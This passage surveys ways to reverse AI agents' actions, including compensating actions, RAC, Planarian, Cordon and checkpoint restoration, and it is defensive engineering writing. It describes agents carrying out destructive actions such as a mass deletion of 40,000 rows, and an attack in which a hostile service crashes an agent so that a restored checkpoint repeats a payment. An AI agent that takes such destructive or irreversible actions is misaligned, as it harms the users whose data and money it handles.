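The compensating actions run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If an agent creates a user and then gives that user a key, the key has to be removed before the user. Unlike an ordinary transaction, a saga lets other people see its intermediate steps. If an agent books the last hotel room, cancelling a minute later doesn't help someone who tried to book it in between.

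A compensating action can also do harm if the original action never happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message does not prove that a request had no effect. If a payment service's reply is lost, an agent that assumes the charge succeeded may refund money that was never taken, and one that assumes it failed may charge the customer again. The agent's program should check with the payment service whether the charge went through before issuing a refund or trying the charge again.

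Programmers of ordinary business software can write the compensating actions in advance, but an agent's software has to record the steps as the agent chooses them and find the matching compensating actions afterwards.

### Software that lets agents undo their work

*GoEX* (2024), an early design for reversing an agent's changes, proposed letting people judge the results afterwards instead of approving each step. This is reasonable only if they can reverse the results or limit the damage. If a service had no undo, GoEX's software could prepare one, for example by copying an email before the agent deleted it.

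Such designs were still unusual two years later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. The 27 include systems that only correct an agent's own memory. Systems that could undo an outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion, were rarer still.

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, logs every tool call and pairs each tool with another that undoes its effect, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". Developers can list the pairs, or RAC can use a language model to find them. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally reverses the completed steps in order.

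The researchers compared RAC with ordinary agents and with SagaLLM, a 2025 system that plans the whole task and its compensating actions in advance. On customer-service tasks with predictable failures, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in at least 97% of cases. In a harder test, the most relevant to reversal, the agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings because the third always failed. RAC did this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agents in none. When the researchers replaced the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs.

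Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. However, when they removed the limits on an impossible scheduling task, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped, each of which could have been a real cancellation on a live system.

RAC would probably not have helped Dana by itself, because it normally starts when something fails, and her agent's deletion succeeded. It also treats a tool with no known way to undo it as having no side effects, so it would do nothing about a sent email. A safer default would be to ask a person before using any such tool.

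**Saving the old data before each change.** *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a program between the agent and its database. Before the agent changes or deletes rows, the program saves their old contents. It also records which rows the change affected, all in the same transaction as the change. To roll back, it restores the saved contents in reverse order. It rejects any request it could not reverse. Files and running processes on the agent's own machine go back to a snapshot taken at the same point, so they match the database.

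Planarian added 3% to completion time in a test of 50 database tasks. Guo and colleagues replayed the same recorded agent requests with and without Planarian, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how a live agent would behave after a rollback. The prototype can reverse only changes made in SQL through its own database connection.

Saving the rows before deletion looks well worth that overhead. If Dana's agent had used Planarian, the 40,000 rows would have been ready to reinsert, without restoring a side copy. However, the guarantee holds only if nobody else is changing the data the agent uses, and customers change Dana's database all the time. Suppose the agent alters an address at 14:05 and the customer corrects it at 14:15. Restoring the saved value would overwrite the customer's correction. The program would have to check whether each row had changed since the agent's edit,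 and leave conflicts to a person.

**Holding changes back.** The Cordon system makes some reversals unnecessary by delaying the agent's changes until its task is finished. The agent works on a separate version of its files, and its emails and requests to outside services wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks all the planned changes together and either releases or discards them. In 45 risky tasks that Chen and colleagues constructed, an ordinary agent carried out the harmful action every time. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Cordon blocked the tasks involving mass deletion because the number of deletions exceeded a set limit. This rule could also have caught the deletion at 14:05 if it had gone through a tool that Cordon controlled.

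The researchers also ran five failed tasks three times each, rolled them back and checked whether the work could continue. They compared Cordon with Git, the version-control system many programmers use to undo changes:

| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left behind | Runs that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
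| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The leftover changes matter much more to a person than the times do. Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git was not tracking. Running the clean command as well removed these files but did not repair a changed file permission. A developer who relies on Git to undo an agent's work may therefore have a folder that differs from the original in ways that are hard to see.

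Delaying changes slows work. When a person had to approve each risky task, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Some actions also can't wait. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's answer has to send the question first. Cordon can't take back an email or a request after releasing it, and can only keep a record for whoever has to deal with the consequences.

### When restoring the agent repeats its actions

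Some systems save the state of both the agent and its environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both to an earlier checkpoint and gives the agent information from its previous attempts so that it can try something else. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this requires an environment that can take snapshots. A bank or an email provider will not restore its systems to an earlier state to match a customer's agent.

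If a company restores an agent to an earlier state without reversing the agent's actions, the agent may repeat them. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money and then contacts a service that confirms receipts. An attacker controls the service and sends a reply that crashes the agent. The company restores the agent from a checkpoint made before the transfer, and the agent pays again. Banks often detect repeated requests by their reference number, but the model generates a new number the second time, so the bank treats the payment as new.

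None of the 12 agent frameworks the study reviewed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The study proposes keeping a log of effects on outside systems that survives the restoration, so that the agent's software can return the recorded result instead of sending the request again. In Dana's case, this is another reason to keep the agent's logs separate from anything the team rolls back. The study also collected reports from users of the code editor Cursor whose undo command had reverted the work of unrelated agents. A careless rollback would remove Dana's release in a similar way.

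*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes moving much of this work to the services. Each service would accept an identifier for the agent's task, pass it to any other service it calls, and be able to reverse everything done under it. Dana's team could then ask the database, the cloud account and the network to reverse `run-12`, and her deployment would stay because it belongs to no agent's task. Some changes would remain provisional until the agent's software confirmed them. The paper does not settle how long a service should hold a provisional change when a task runs for hours, since cancelling too early would interrupt legitimate work. Every service the agent uses would also have to support the scheme, including ones like the gym's booking system, which did not check who was cancelling a place.
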